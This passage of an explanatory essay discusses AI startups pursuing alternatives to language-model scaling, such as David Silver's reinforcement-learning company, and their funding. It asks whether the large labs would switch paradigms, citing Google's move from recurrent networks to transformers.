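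Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion in April. Silver describes human data as a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and learning from experience as a renewable one, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Two of his investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn everything from the consequences of its own actions. Reinforcement learning is an old technique, but using it to replace learning from text altogether would change the basis of today's AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that in September the company was still worth about $5 billion and had hired six more "cofounders".

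Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond current language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The company announced $1 billion in funding in 2024. Press reports suggest it has since raised considerably more, though the total is less certain. It has published almost nothing about its methods. The Decoder also reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, is working on continual learning at Core Automation.

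A company with a billion dollars could spend half of it renting chips at the price assumed above and run nearly 300 tests of 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies like these can therefore find out whether an idea improves with scale, which few academic groups could do. But each has committed to its founder's favourite approach, so together they cover only a few of the possibilities. Investors may also lose patience before the research pays off.

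### Would the largest companies switch?

These founders' careers fit Alexander's view that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. LeCun left Meta, Silver left Google DeepMind, and Sutskever and Tworek left OpenAI, though people also leave large companies for money and independence.

A new paradigm can arrive while the old one is still improving. In late 2016, Google moved its translation service to a recurrent network, which worked much better than the old system. Within a year, Google researchers published the transformer, even though recurrent networks were still getting better. The researchers took very little risk because their experiments fit on one machine.

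Alexander's claim is therefore more convincing for the largest training runs than for research. A company that gives a tenth of its research compute to unusual ideas loses little if they all fail. But if it bases its next main model on one of them and the idea fails, it could fall a year behind its rivals.

Large companies can also invest in startups that take the risk of trying a new approach. Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable Intelligence, and Nvidia invested in AMI Labs. Amazon joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million funding round for Odyssey ML, which builds models that simulate the physical world, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in AI, so its investments are weak evidence of which approach it expects to win. Google's investment is stronger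 evidence because Google develops leading language models itself.

If language models stopped improving, companies would probably get some warning. The gains from larger pretraining runs might shrink first, while better training after pretraining still helped, which would give researchers time to test alternatives. The greater danger is that companies would have to search for a new idea just as money became scarce. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and many would probably stop if it didn't, though the existing computers would remain.
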